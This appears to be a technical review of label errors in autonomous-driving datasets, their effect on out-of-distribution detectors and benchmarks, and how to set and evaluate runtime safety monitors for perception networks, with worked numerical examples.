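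A network trained on inserted errors also has an advantage when the same program generates the test errors. In one of the paper's experiments, leaving out the camera image raised AP slightly, from 61.7% to 62.9%. This suggests that the network finds inserted errors mainly by comparing the label map with the map predicted by the ordinary segmentation network. That comparison fails if the segmentation network has learned the same mistake that the label contains.

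### Ranking by confidence alone

The 2026 re-annotation made it possible to compare methods on thousands of real errors. Penquitt and colleagues took all detections without a matching label and ranked them in several ways. The simplest ranking uses the detector's confidence. ObjectLab also considers how suspicious the labels of the whole image look. MetaDetect trains a small model to estimate from the detector's output whether a box is correct. The loss ranking of Schubert and colleagues needs a two-stage detector, so it ran on Cascade R-CNN, while the others used Grounding DINO.

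The table gives precision and recall at the threshold with the best F1, for all errors and for the strict count of large, clear ones.

| Ranking | KITTI, all errors | KITTI, strict | Cityscapes, all errors | Cityscapes, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 56.6% / 62.3% | 20.4% / 48.8% | 28.1% / 43.8% | 20.6% / 47.4% |
| ObjectLab | 41.0% / 33.5% | 23.4% / 27.7% | 24.0% / 38.8% | 17.3% / 41.7% |
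| MetaDetect | 51.2% / 15.9% | 35.6% / 47.6% | 24.1% / 33.5% | 21.2% / 34.6% |
| Loss | 21.3% / 24.8% | 4.8% / 14.5% | 18.9% / 41.5% | 10.6% / 36.0% |

Ranking by plain confidence beats the more elaborate methods in three of the four columns. Its lead on KITTI holds only on the full count, which includes the "don't care" regions. Any method that boxes distant cars there gets credit for finding errors, though KITTI's makers would not call them errors. On the strict count, MetaDetect is clearly better. It learned from the original labels which kinds of box KITTI's annotators usually accept, so it probably flags fewer of the objects they left out on purpose.

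The loss ranking did well on inserted errors but comes last here. This may be partly because Cascade R-CNN was trained on the same flawed labels and had learned to miss the objects they omit, whereas Grounding DINO had learned from other data. A developer should at least try a detector that has never been trained on the dataset's labels, and use its plain confidence score as the baseline for any more complicated method.

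### Three-dimensional labels

LiDAR labels can be wrong in more ways than image labels, because a three-dimensional box also has a depth, a height and a heading. A box may fit the car in the camera image and still be a metre too far back.

LidarMetaDetect, published in 2024, extends MetaDetect to boxes predicted from LiDAR scans. A small model estimates the quality of each box from quantities such as its confidence, its size and the points inside it, without changing the detector. If the estimate is high and no label matches, the box goes to a reviewer. Riedlinger and colleagues tried this on KITTI and nuScenes, and a manual check of the flagged boxes confirmed annotation errors in both. They had no re-annotated LiDAR labels to compare against, as there are for camera images, so the share of errors that the method misses is unknown. Reviewers would also need the camera image beside the scan,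 because five LiDAR points on an object 50 metres away rarely show whether its label is right.

### Correcting KITTI's pedestrians

After a suspicious label is found, someone has to decide what the right label is. Penquitt's study of KITTI pedestrians covers both steps, using 1,497 images with 896 original pedestrian labels. Annotators first produced careful reference labels for these images, and an expert check of 200 images found that the reference labels missed only two of 379 pedestrians.

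The correction procedure starts with a detector, either YOLOX or Cascade R-CNN, whose boxes become proposals. One of the methods above may rank these proposals. Crowd workers then see one box at a time and answer a short question about it. Asking whether the box shows a pedestrian combines two questions, so a more careful version asks separately whether it shows a real human and what the person is doing. Multiplying the share of "human" answers by the share of "standing or walking" answers gives the probability of a pedestrian. For example, shares of 90% and 80% give 72%.

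| Review of one box | Answers | Working time | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it a pedestrian?" | 11 | 38 s | 0.41 |
| Human, and activity | 22 | 57 s | 0.29 |
| The same, with more answers for doubtful boxes | 33 on average | 78 s | 0.26 |
| Reference labels | 48 on average | 125 s | 0.24 |

For comparison, drawing one box by hand took 44 seconds, excluding checking. Crowd workers were paid €4.50 an hour, so a review costs about 5 cents with the single question and 10 cents with the most careful of the three procedures.

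The cheaper review, which asks a single question, introduced several hundred new errors when judged against the reference labels. Penquitt concludes that low-quality review can add more errors than it removes. With 11 answers, the estimated probability is so imprecise that many boxes fall on the wrong side of the threshold by chance.

The reference contains 330 missing or misplaced pedestrians that are at least 25 pixels high and have 80% agreement. YOLOX proposed 186 of them and Cascade R-CNN 260, so the detectors missed 44% and 21%. The paper also reports that even the best methods miss up to 66% of the errors, but that figure includes small and doubtful pedestrians. Better ranking would not help with these, because a pedestrian without a box never reaches a reviewer. The detectors had trained on labels with few small pedestrians and drew few small boxes.

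The estimate that 18% of the pedestrian labels are missing or inaccurate depends on the same choices. It is the number of clear errors outside the "don't care" regions (206) divided by the total of those errors and the 896 original labels. Including every size, region and doubtful case raises the number of errors to 862 and the share to 49%.

### Working out a review budget

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 labels, of which 300 are wrong. A method makes 500 proposals with a precision of 40%, so reviewers find 200 errors. The recall is 200/300, or 67%, and 100 errors remain. Reviewers would have found about 15 errors by checking 500 labels at random.

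Based on the working times in the pedestrian study, crowd workers would need about five hours (€24) to review the 500 proposals with the single question, and eleven hours (€49) with the most careful procedure. Both amounts are small enough that the better review is worth paying for.

The reviewers' own mistakes change the sum. If they judge 5% of all proposals wrongly, they correct 190 of the 200 errors and spoil 15 of the 300 labels that were right. The dataset then has 125 wrong labels instead of 100. In general, with a precision *p* and an error rate *e* among reviewers, *N* proposals change the number of wrong labels by

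*N* · ((1 − *p*)*e* − *p*(1 − *e*)) = *N* · (*e* − *p*).

The review therefore adds more label errors than it removes if the reviewers' error rate exceeds the precision of the proposals. This is unlikely at 40% precision. But the trained network reached only 6.6% precision on real Cityscapes errors, so 500 proposals contain 33 label errors. Reviewers with a 5% error rate would correct 31 of them and introduce 23 new ones, so reviewing all 500 proposals would remove a net eight errors.

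In practice, the developer doesn't know how many labels are wrong in total, so they can measure precision but not recall. To estimate recall, people have to search a random sample of whole images from scratch, because a sample of existing labels leaves out objects that were never labelled. It also makes sense to review the label of a nearby pedestrian before that of a distant parked car, even if the car ranks higher.

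### When the disagreement is in the image

Many suspicious labels have no clear correction. Annotators reached 80% agreement on only 3,241 of the 6,650 missing objects in KITTI outside the "don't care" regions. They were divided on the rest, typically over a dark shape at the end of a street or a vehicle somewhere between a car and a van. Penquitt and colleagues also had three experts sort KITTI boxes into "clearly", "maybe" and "not" the proposed class. A single expert chose the same category as the average of all three in only 74% of cases.

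A soft label records how annotators' votes are split. If six of 11 annotators choose "car" and five choose "van", the soft label is 55% car and 45% van. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy −Σₖ *qₖ* log *pₖ*, where *q* is the label and *p* the prediction. For a given *q*, this loss is lowest when *p* equals *q*. With the soft label above, a prediction of 55% car and 45% van has a loss of 0.69, and a prediction of 99% car and 1% van has a loss of 2.1. With the hard label "car", the loss would be lowest for a prediction of 100% car, even though five annotators chose "van".

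If an image does not show whether a vehicle is a car or a van, replacing "car" with "van" does not correct the label, and a soft label is the right one. A hard label is better if a later frame shows the vehicle from nearby or the LiDAR scan shows its height, because either provides the missing information.

Disagreement can also come from the annotation process. In the pedestrian study, some annotators drew boxes around the whole body, including the part behind a parked car, and others only around the visible part. If less than half of the person is visible, the two boxes have an IoU below 50% and one of them counts as misplaced, although each is correct under its annotator's rule. Settling this would take a sentence in the guidelines about which box to draw, rather than more votes.

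Showing workers a proposed class can also bias their votes. In the re-annotation, workers saw a proposed class and could confirm it. On a sample of Cityscapes objects, the proposed class received an average of 89% of the votes, compared with 83% when workers saw no proposal. There was no such effect on KITTI. Asking without a proposal took about twice as long, so the researchers corrected the votes statistically instead, but this removed only about a tenth of the bias on Cityscapes.

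A test set with soft labels needs a different measure, because AP is calculated as if every label were certain. Penquitt and colleagues propose average similarity, which replaces precision with one minus the share of probability that would have to move to turn the prediction into the soft label. For correctly located objects on Cityscapes, that share averaged 20% with YOLOv8-L and 36% with Grounding DINO. Grounding DINO still had the better average similarity overall because it found more objects.

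Training on soft labels has helped only a little so far. It mostly improved the calibration of RT-DETR-L, but it lowered the calibration error of YOLOv8-L on only two of four datasets. The researchers suspect this is because the existing loss functions were tuned for hard labels. Soft labels are still useful for deciding what to review, because a mismatch that 10 of 11 people would call a mistake is more worth checking than one where the votes are split.

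## How wrong labels mislead OOD detectors and their tests

An OOD detector usually learns what counts as familiar from the same labels as the network it monitors. Errors in those labels can weaken the detector, and errors in its test data can make it look better or worse than it is. The broadest experiments on noisy training labels used everyday photographs instead of road scenes, so they show how detectors can fail but are weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a vehicle.

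### Twenty scores on noisy labels

In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) tested 20 OOD scores on 396 image classifiers, including maximum softmax probability, energy and Mahalanobis distance. The scores are all post-hoc, so a developer can add them to a trained network without retraining it.

The researchers trained the classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs, or on Clothing1M, a set of product photographs. Each dataset has clean labels and real noisy ones, which came from crowd workers for CIFAR and from shopping websites for Clothing1M. Depending on the set, 9% to 40% of the noisy labels are wrong. For every noisy set, the researchers also made two artificial versions with the same share of errors. One spread the errors evenly over all images, and the other matched how often each pair of classes is mixed up in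 the real labels. The unfamiliar test images came from seven other collections, including house numbers, food and satellite pictures.

When only 9% of CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the median AUROC over all models fell by more than 5%. The table gives each score's best AUROC with clean labels and with real label noise. GRAM, the most robust score overall, compares correlations between features at several layers with the range found in training.

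| Score | CIFAR-10: clean / 9% wrong / 40% wrong | CIFAR-100: clean / 40% wrong | Clothing1M: clean / 38% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 91.3% / 85.2% / 82.5% | 79.9% / 70.9% | 77.6% / 66.0% |
| Energy | 91.3% / 84.9% / 83.0% | 81.4% / 73.7% | 85.2% / 76.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.1% / 87.9% / 86.7% | 80.1% / 75.0% | 87.1% / 91.0% |
| GRAM | 94.5% / 89.5% / 88.6% | 82.9% / 76.3% | 91.0% / 89.1% |

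On CIFAR-10, most of the drop in detection performance occurs by the time 9% of the labels are wrong. These figures are best cases, picked separately for each score and label set using the test results, so a developer should expect worse performance. GRAM is an especially risky choice because it did well on a convolutional network but often did worse than guessing on the other two network types, one of which was a transformer.

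Humblot-Renaux and colleagues conclude that evenly spread label errors are the hardest for most methods, and recommend them as a worst-case test. But on Clothing1M, most scores had their lowest best-case AUROC with the real errors, so a developer should not rely on artificial noise alone.

Most scores barely separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the network had misclassified, which matters even more for a runtime monitor. Maximum softmax probability had a median AUROC of about 50% on this task, the same as guessing. Only four of the 20 scores had a median of at least 60%, and none of the others exceeded 55%. Suppose a network misclassifies 500 of 10,000 familiar objects and also receives 50 unknown ones. If a score cannot separate the misclassified objects from the unknown ones, a threshold that catches 40 of the unknown objects will also flag roughly 400 of the misclassified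 ones.

A more accurate network makes fewer such mistakes, which raises its overall AUROC, but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that accuracy hardly affected how well a score separated the remaining mistakes from unknown images. They repeated the test with networks pretrained on ImageNet, which had to detect unknown bird species and aircraft models, and label noise again pulled AUROC towards 50% even with pretraining. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 post-hoc methods on 56 versions of one network that differed only in how they were trained, and also found accuracy an unreliable guide to OOD detection.

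### How a wrong label reaches the score

Wrong labels make a network less confident about everything. Suppose there are ten classes and 40% of the labels are wrong, spread evenly over the other nine. A network that learns these frequencies gives an ordinary image a 60% probability for its true class and 4.4% for each of the others. The gap between the highest logit and each of the others is log(0.6/0.044), or 2.6. With 1% wrong labels, it would be 6.8. The network's confidence on familiar images therefore falls towards the low levels that should distinguish unfamiliar ones.

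Later in training, a large network starts to memorise individual wrong labels. If a van is wrongly labelled "car", the network has to place the van's features among those of cars to predict that label with confidence. An unknown object with similar features may then also get a confident "car" label. Stopping training early, when accuracy on a clean validation set is highest, improved OOD detection for almost all of the 20 methods.

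Wrong labels also distort distances between features, even if the features are good. Suppose the features of cars vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 along one axis, and those of vans vary by the same amount around 5. If a tenth of the objects labelled "car" are really vans, the computed mean for cars moves to 0.5 and the standard deviation grows to 1.8. A sofa at −6 is then 3.6 standard deviations from the car mean instead of 6. This is the same distance as that of a pedestrian in an unusual pose who is 3.6 standard deviations from the mean of a correctly labelled class.

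Despite this, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues got better Mahalanobis scores when they computed the class statistics from the large, noisy training set than when they used 1,000 to 7,500 clean validation images. So a small clean sample cannot replace the training data. A density fitted without labels, such as the frame-level monitor of Keser and colleagues, doesn't use class statistics, so wrong labels cannot affect it in this way.

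Researchers have since worked on training methods that tolerate label noise. *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2025) combines a corrected training loss with a low-rank decomposition, which separates the main patterns in the data from the rest. It reports better results than earlier methods on several benchmarks. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) addresses the conflict between learning from noisy labels and detecting OOD inputs, which it calls "uncertainty collapse".

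### Leaving out what the network got wrong

A simpler remedy is to leave doubtful samples out when fitting the monitor. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, report that removing training samples that the network misclassifies gives better monitors. They assume that the labels are right. Their ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, and the features of these images were often outliers within their class.

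They tested the idea on one monitor, Outside-the-Box, which draws a box around the training features of each class and rejects anything outside it. Leaving out the misclassified samples raised the share of network errors that the monitor caught from 75% to 77% on average over 54 test scenarios. Precision stayed at 68% after rounding, although a statistical test found it slightly worse. The gain in errors caught is small but consistent, and it probably depends on the type of monitor, because a single outlier can enlarge a box but hardly moves an average.

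This remedy does little against wrong labels that the network has memorised. If a van is labelled "car" and the network has learned to predict "car" for it, the prediction counts as correct and the van stays in the data. To find such samples, the developer needs predictions from a network that was not trained on them, as in confident learning.

### Unlabelled objects in street scenes

Wrong class labels are rarer in driving data than in these experiments. Missing and misplaced boxes are more common there, and a test on street scenes suggests that they do more harm.

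In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026), Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues trained object detectors with an extra class for unknown objects. They used an image generator to add 90 kinds of object, such as penguins, sofas and crates, to street images, and used Grounding DINO to draw a box around each added object. The training images contained 15,604 of these synthetic objects.

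In one experiment, the researchers left 2,741 stand-ins in the images without labels. Instance AP on RoadAnomaly fell from 26.0% to 20.0% for a detector with a fixed list of classes, and from 29.3% to 20.1% for Grounding DINO. When they removed the same objects from the images, AP was 25.8% and 28.4%, respectively. Most of the loss therefore came not from having fewer examples but from the missing labels, which taught the detectors to treat the objects they were supposed to find as background.

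Misplaced boxes did even more damage. AP on RoadObstacle was 1.3% with the original boxes, which marked where the generator was supposed to paint, and 46.9% with boxes refined by Grounding DINO. Instance AP drops sharply when boxes are loose, so the detector may have found many of the objects but outlined them badly. Some objects also had the wrong class. In 1,307 of 9,952 attempts to replace a car, the generator painted another car, which was then labelled unknown. Correcting these cases raised AP for ordinary cars from 51.0% to 54.7%.

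Ordinary driving datasets leave unknown objects unlabelled by design, because annotators label only the listed classes. A box detector trained on a recording in which an unlabelled dog crosses the road learns to treat dogs as background. The remedy is to label the dog as unknown or to exclude that part of the image from the training loss.

In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) deliberately fine-tune detectors to treat stand-ins for unknown objects as background. This cut false detections on images of unknown objects by 91% for a YOLO detector trained on BDD100K. That is an improvement if the only concern is that a detector will label a mattress "car". But a vehicle may brake for a mattress labelled "car", and if the detector ignores the mattress, the vehicle has no reason to brake unless another component notices the obstacle.

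### Known objects in tests of unknown ones

A widely used benchmark for OOD object detection comes from VOS, a detector published in 2022. Its familiar images are from BDD100K or from Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 classes, and its unfamiliar images are from COCO and Open Images. The unfamiliar images are assumed to contain no known classes, so every detection in them counts as a mistake.

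In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found that this assumption is false. They counted 106 supposedly unfamiliar images with people or parts of people, 142 with dining tables, which are a Pascal VOC class, and four with other known objects. Wu and colleagues estimate that up to 13% of the objects detected in the unfamiliar images belong to known classes. Their examples include cars, which Montoya and colleagues do not list, so a single manual review may miss some known objects.

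Contamination lowers the scores of good detectors. If an "unfamiliar" image shows four cars and the detector finds 90% of all cars, the benchmark counts, on average, 3.6 correct detections as mistakes. Contamination also limits how well any OOD detector can score. With 13% contamination, even a perfect one would have an AUROC of about 93.5% and an FPR95 (here again the share of detections labeled unfamiliar that it accepts) of about 12%.

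The familiar images have the reverse fault, since some contain camels and penguins, and this affects the alarm threshold. Suppose a developer sets the threshold to reject 5% of 1,000 detections in familiar images, and 20 of the 50 rejected detections are camels that the detector took for horses. Only 30 of the 980 familiar objects, or 3.1%, are then rejected, so the threshold is looser than intended and lets more unknown objects through. Wu and colleagues recommend labelling objects like the camels and penguins as unknown, so that rejecting them counts as correct.

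Montoya and colleagues first used the labels to remove images automatically, then inspected the rest by hand. For Pascal VOC, they also added new images and sorted them by similarity to the known classes. A fox, for example, counts as near to "dog". The effect of the contamination is hard to isolate because they changed the images and the measures together. The new measures revealed a larger problem. In one of the old test sets, a detector trained on BDD100K drew no box in 59% of the images, and AUROC leaves such images out.

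On the two curated test sets for BDD100K, the best OOD score reached AUROCs of 96.6% and 97.7% with an ordinary Faster R-CNN detector. Yet methods based on internal features found only about 9% of the labelled unknown objects on average, and methods based on the network's output found about 3%. These figures also depend on complete labels, because the new measures count a correctly detected unknown object as a false alarm if nobody has labelled it.

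Image-classification benchmarks had the same fault earlier. *OpenOOD* (2022) removed 1,207 supposedly unfamiliar images that belonged to CIFAR-10 classes. *In or Out?* (2023) checked 400 images from each of several test sets for ImageNet and found known classes in more than half of those from Places and from Species.

### Sorting flagged samples

A high OOD score in a labelled recording may indicate a label error, an unknown object or a familiar object that is hard for the network to recognise. Most scores cannot distinguish these causes, so the developer needs other evidence. The following procedure is a proposal based on the results above, and it has not yet been shown to work as a whole.

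Grouping the flagged samples before anyone looks at them saves work. *Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval* (2022) followed flagged patches of road from frame to frame and clustered those with similar features. Some clusters contained dogs, balls, bags or skateboards, while others contained false alarms such as legs, pavements and shadows. A reviewer can judge a cluster of shadows all at once, but should still open a few samples from each cluster, because a dark object may be hidden among the shadows.

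The reviewer needs the neighbouring frames and the LiDAR scan as well as the flagged image. Several people should identify the object without seeing the label or a proposed class, since a proposal can bias their answers. They should be able to answer "none of the listed classes" or "cannot tell". A detector not trained on these labels can provide a further check.

| Evidence | Label error | Unknown object | Hard familiar case |
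|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' answers | A listed class, but the label is different, misplaced or missing | None of the listed classes | A listed class that matches the label, or divided answers |
| Detector trained on other data | Confidently contradicts the label | Fits no listed class well, or finds nothing | Often agrees with the label, with low confidence |
| Similar objects in the training data | Many, mostly with a different label | Few, or present without labels | Few if the object is rare, many if the view is poor |
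| What to do | Correct the label and search for the same mistake elsewhere | Label it as unknown in every frame | Keep the label and the sample |

The reviewers' answers should decide whether an object is unfamiliar, because distance from the training data can mislead. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2022) points out that a dataset recorded only in Europe lacks objects that are not sold there. An American pickup truck may therefore lie far from all the training examples even though "truck" is on the class list. Such a pickup is a rare example of a familiar class, and the developer should collect more examples like it.

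If the reviewers find a label error, the developer should correct it, retrain the network and then recompute the monitor's class statistics and threshold. Correcting the label alone leaves the network with features it learned from the wrong label.

The developer must remove any unknown object from the images that define "familiar" for the threshold. The developer also has to decide whether the object needs its own class, which makes sense for auto-rickshaws in a vehicle meant for India but not for a single sofa. The developer should put some unknown objects in the test set and keep them, along with all other frames from the same drive, out of training.

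Deleting hard familiar cases from the test set would hide real failures, though these are the most tempting cases to delete. The developer may leave them out when fitting the monitor, as Guérin and colleagues did, but should keep them for training and testing the perception network. If the reviewers still disagree after seeing every frame and the scan, the sample should get a soft label.

Some samples fit two columns. An auto-rickshaw labelled "car" is both an unknown object and a label error, and changing the label to "van" would fix neither problem. The developer should treat it as unknown. A recording from a vehicle on the road has no label to check, so the error may lie in the training data instead. The developer can search those data for similar objects, using features from a model trained without the labels, to see whether annotators mislabelled or skipped them.

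Reviewing only flagged samples biases a test set in favour of the detector that flagged them, because the labels improve where it raised an alarm and stay wrong where it missed something. Reviewers should therefore also search a random selection of whole frames without alarms.

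## Setting the alarm threshold and measuring whether it makes driving safer

A runtime monitor raises an alarm when its OOD score exceeds a threshold. Keser and colleagues tested frame-level monitors at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar frames. This threshold would be useless in a moving vehicle because it raises false alarms on the other 5%, and the camera delivers tens of thousands of frames an hour, nearly all of them familiar.

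### Why almost every alarm is false

Suppose a camera records 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, and one frame in 100,000 is unfamiliar. The camera then records an average of 0.36 unfamiliar frames an hour, and a detector with 95% recall catches 0.34 an hour. If the detector also flags 5% of familiar frames, it raises 1,800 false alarms an hour, so only about one alarm in 5,300 is real.

In general, if a share *π* of frames is unfamiliar and the detector has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, the share of alarms that are real is

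precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

When false alarms greatly outnumber real ones, precision is close to *πr*/*f*. Raising recall from 95% to 100% then barely improves precision, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth makes it about ten times higher. It therefore makes sense to choose a tolerable false-alarm rate first and then measure the recall that remains. One false alarm in ten hours is one in 360,000 frames, a false-positive rate of about 0.0003%. If the detector still had 95% recall at that threshold, about three in four alarms would be real. FPR95 does not show whether recall would stay that high, and confirming such a low false-positive rate takes a lot of driving in familiar scenes.

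The figure of one frame in 100,000 is an assumption. A detector trained on Cityscapes would encounter unfamiliar vehicles constantly in an Indian city, so far more of its alarms would be real.

A threshold may also produce more false alarms in use than it did on validation data. *RESCUE* (2026), which tests monitors for robot arms, set one monitor to a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data and measured 26.5% afterwards. A vehicle could have the same problem when it moves to a new city or the season changes.

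A false alarm does not always lead to needless braking. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) uses a formula from ISO 21448, a standard on hazards caused by the limits of a system's intended functions:

rate of hazardous behaviour = rate of the trigger × probability of that behaviour given the trigger.

The rate of needless emergency braking is the rate of false collision predictions multiplied by the probability that the braking logic acts on one. If the vehicle brakes on one in 1,000 of the 1,800 hourly false alarms, it brakes needlessly 1.8 times an hour. The same formula works for missed objects. If an unknown object lies in the lane once in 1,000 hours and the system misses 5% of such objects, it misses one every 20,000 hours.

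### Combining several frames

The average of 1,800 false alarms an hour holds whether or not errors in successive frames are independent, but independence affects how the alarms are spread out. If the errors are independent, a false alarm occurs about every two seconds. If they are correlated, all 1,800 might come from three minutes of driving into a low sun, which the vehicle could treat as a single event. Frames that do show something unfamiliar also come in runs. A mattress that stays in view for three seconds fills 30 frames, so 0.36 unfamiliar frames an hour would mean one such object every 83 hours.

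If the monitor raised an alarm only after five flagged frames in a row, a false-positive rate of 5% per frame would produce about one false alarm every 94 hours, if false positives were independent between frames. The rule delays the alarm by up to half a second, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres.

However, successive frames usually show the same shadow or wet patch. Suppose the detector still flags 5% of familiar frames, but a flagged frame is followed by another 90% of the time. The flagged frames then form 180 runs an hour, averaging ten frames each. Of these runs, 118 last at least five frames, so the rule produces 118 false alarms an hour instead of one in 94 hours. Developers should therefore measure how long false alarms last on recorded drives before relying on such a rule.

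Assuming that missed detections are independent can also make missed objects look much rarer than they are. Salvi, Weiss and Trapp (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, describe a vehicle that follows objects with a tracker. The tracker loses a stopped car after nine missed detections in a row, and five more lead to a crash. They assume a speed of 40 km/h, a stopped car every 500 metres and a miss rate of about 23%. To be cautious, they first count every miss as a crash, which gives about 18 crashes an hour. If a crash instead takes 14 misses in a row and the misses are independent, the rate falls to about one crash in ten million hours. The true rate depends on how often the detector keeps missing the same car, which neither calculation measures.

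A monitor can also check whether predictions are consistent across successive frames. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes monitors that look for objects that disappear and reappear or change class from one frame to the next. These checks can catch errors on familiar objects, but they miss a mattress that the network labels "road" in every frame.

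### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should be tested on how well it detects inputs the network gets wrong, because its purpose is to stop wrong predictions from reaching the rest of the system. They call the inputs that a particular network gets right its model scope. The calculations so far instead count any alarm on an unfamiliar frame as correct. But rejecting a correct output on an unfamiliar input only makes the system less available, while accepting a wrong output on a familiar input may be dangerous. Two networks trained on the same data can have different scopes, so the ideal monitor for each would differ.

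In one experiment, brightening photographs from CIFAR-10 reduced a network's accuracy from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightness increased. The images do not become out-of-distribution at any obvious point. A developer who labels them out-of-distribution after the first increase in brightness sets the monitor to reject images even though the network classifies about 80% of them correctly.

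In their main experiment, Guérin and colleagues tested two networks on each of 27 sets of unfamiliar images. The sets contain new classes, familiar images with changed brightness, blur or coarser pixels, and adversarial attacks. They simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. Even with new classes, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because the network also misclassified familiar images. With altered images and adversarial attacks, it missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

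They then compared six real monitors, including energy and Mahalanobis distance, and found that the ranking depended on whether the monitors were judged on catching errors or on detecting unfamiliar images. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it had no such clear lead in detecting unfamiliar images.

These experiments use small photographs, and the share of errors missed depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. That share would probably be higher on the road. Suppose the network makes a mistake in 1% of familiar frames, and one frame in 100,000 is unfamiliar. There would then be about 1,000 errors on familiar frames for every unfamiliar frame, and a perfect OOD detector would catch none of those errors.

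The best reply to Guérin and colleagues is that errors on unknown objects may be impossible to count without ground truth. In image classification, any prediction for an unknown class is wrong by definition. But ordinary road recordings leave unknown objects unlabelled, so if a network labels a mattress "road" or draws no box around it, the error can't be counted. A monitor that flags the mattress would get no credit, and the flag might even be scored as a false alarm. To count the error, someone has to label the mattress as unknown, so the developer still needs OOD labels.

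Unfamiliar scenes are worth recording even when the network handles them correctly, because they can improve the next version. Ferreira and colleagues describe storing frames for later labelling and retraining as common practice in industry. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) connects its monitors to a data recorder for this purpose. One monitor compares the outputs of different perception models, and another looks for new objects and unusual behaviour by familiar ones. The evaluation was qualitative and tested each monitor separately.

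Some of the same researchers now treat the approaches as complementary. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three monitoring tasks: checking that the vehicle is inside its ODD, finding inputs inside the ODD that differ from the training data, and detecting abnormal behaviour by the network. The paper demonstrates the scheme on runway detection for landing aircraft. For a road vehicle, it seems sensible to judge alarms that change the driving by the errors they catch. OOD labels seem useful for testing which scenes the vehicle records and for counting errors on unknown objects.

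### Error against coverage

An error-coverage curve shows how the error changes as the system rejects more predictions. To draw it, the developer accepts only predictions with an uncertainty score below some threshold, calculates the error on those, and repeats this for many thresholds. Coverage is the share of predictions accepted. If the score is useful, the error falls as coverage falls.

In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) drew such curves for three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes. They scored each pixel by the Mahalanobis distance between its class probabilities and those of correctly classified training pixels. Their trial requirement was a risk of at most 15% with coverage of at least 50%. Risk here is one minus the IoU of the accepted pixels, not the probability of a crash.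 The table gives the coverage at 15% risk.

| Test data | PSPNet | DeepLabV3+ with MobileNet | DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, validation | 86.2% | 46.4% | 93.5% |
| A2D2, Germany | 0.3% | 0.01% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

All three networks meet the requirement on Cityscapes, two meet it on the KITTI-360 validation images, and none does on A2D2 or BDD100K. On BDD100K's American streets, rejecting half of the pixels lowers the best network's risk from about 43% to 29%, which is still far above the target. PSPNet had the highest IoU on Cityscapes, but on several datasets its risk rose as the threshold became stricter, because it rejected correct pixels before wrong ones.

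These results are optimistic because Henriksson and colleagues varied the threshold between the smallest and largest distance in each image. They acknowledge that a vehicle could not do this while driving. On the other hand, part of the risk on A2D2 may come from its more detailed classes rather than the networks.

Coverage also counts every pixel equally. A system could keep 99% of its pixels and reject exactly those that show a pedestrian. Henriksson and colleagues warn that rejecting a prediction does not remove the danger and that the vehicle should proceed with caution. An evaluation therefore needs to combine the curve with a measure of how rejections affect driving.

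### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for this. Each situation gets a safety score *S* and a mission score *M*, which describes how well the vehicle gets on with its journey. The measures are averages over all situations:

safety gain = *S* with the monitor − *S* without it,

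residual hazard = *S* with perfect perception − *S* with the monitor,

availability cost = *M* without the monitor − *M* with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard that existed before anyone added the monitor.

Suppose perception is wrong in 50 of 1,000 frames, and the monitor rejects 40 of the wrong outputs and 95 of the 950 correct ones. Let *S* be 0 when the system accepts a wrong output and 1 otherwise, and let *M* be 0 when it rejects a correct output and 1 otherwise. Adding the monitor raises the average of *S* from 0.95 to 0.99, so the safety gain is 0.04 and the residual hazard is 0.01. It also lowers the average of *M* from 1 to 0.905, so the availability cost is 0.095.

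Now suppose only five of the 50 errors are dangerous, and the monitor flags two of them. If *S* counts only dangerous errors and every other alarm reduces *M*, the safety gain is 0.002, the residual hazard is 0.003 and the availability cost is 0.133. The monitor raises the same alarms as before, but it now misses three of the five errors that count.

Guerin and colleagues found a similar difference in CARLA, a driving simulator. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and an emergency brake relies on YOLOv5 to detect the person. The monitor stops the car if image contrast is too low or if detection boxes appear implausibly from one frame to the next. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with smoke, sun flare, rain, dead pixels and other faults.

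| What the scores count | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

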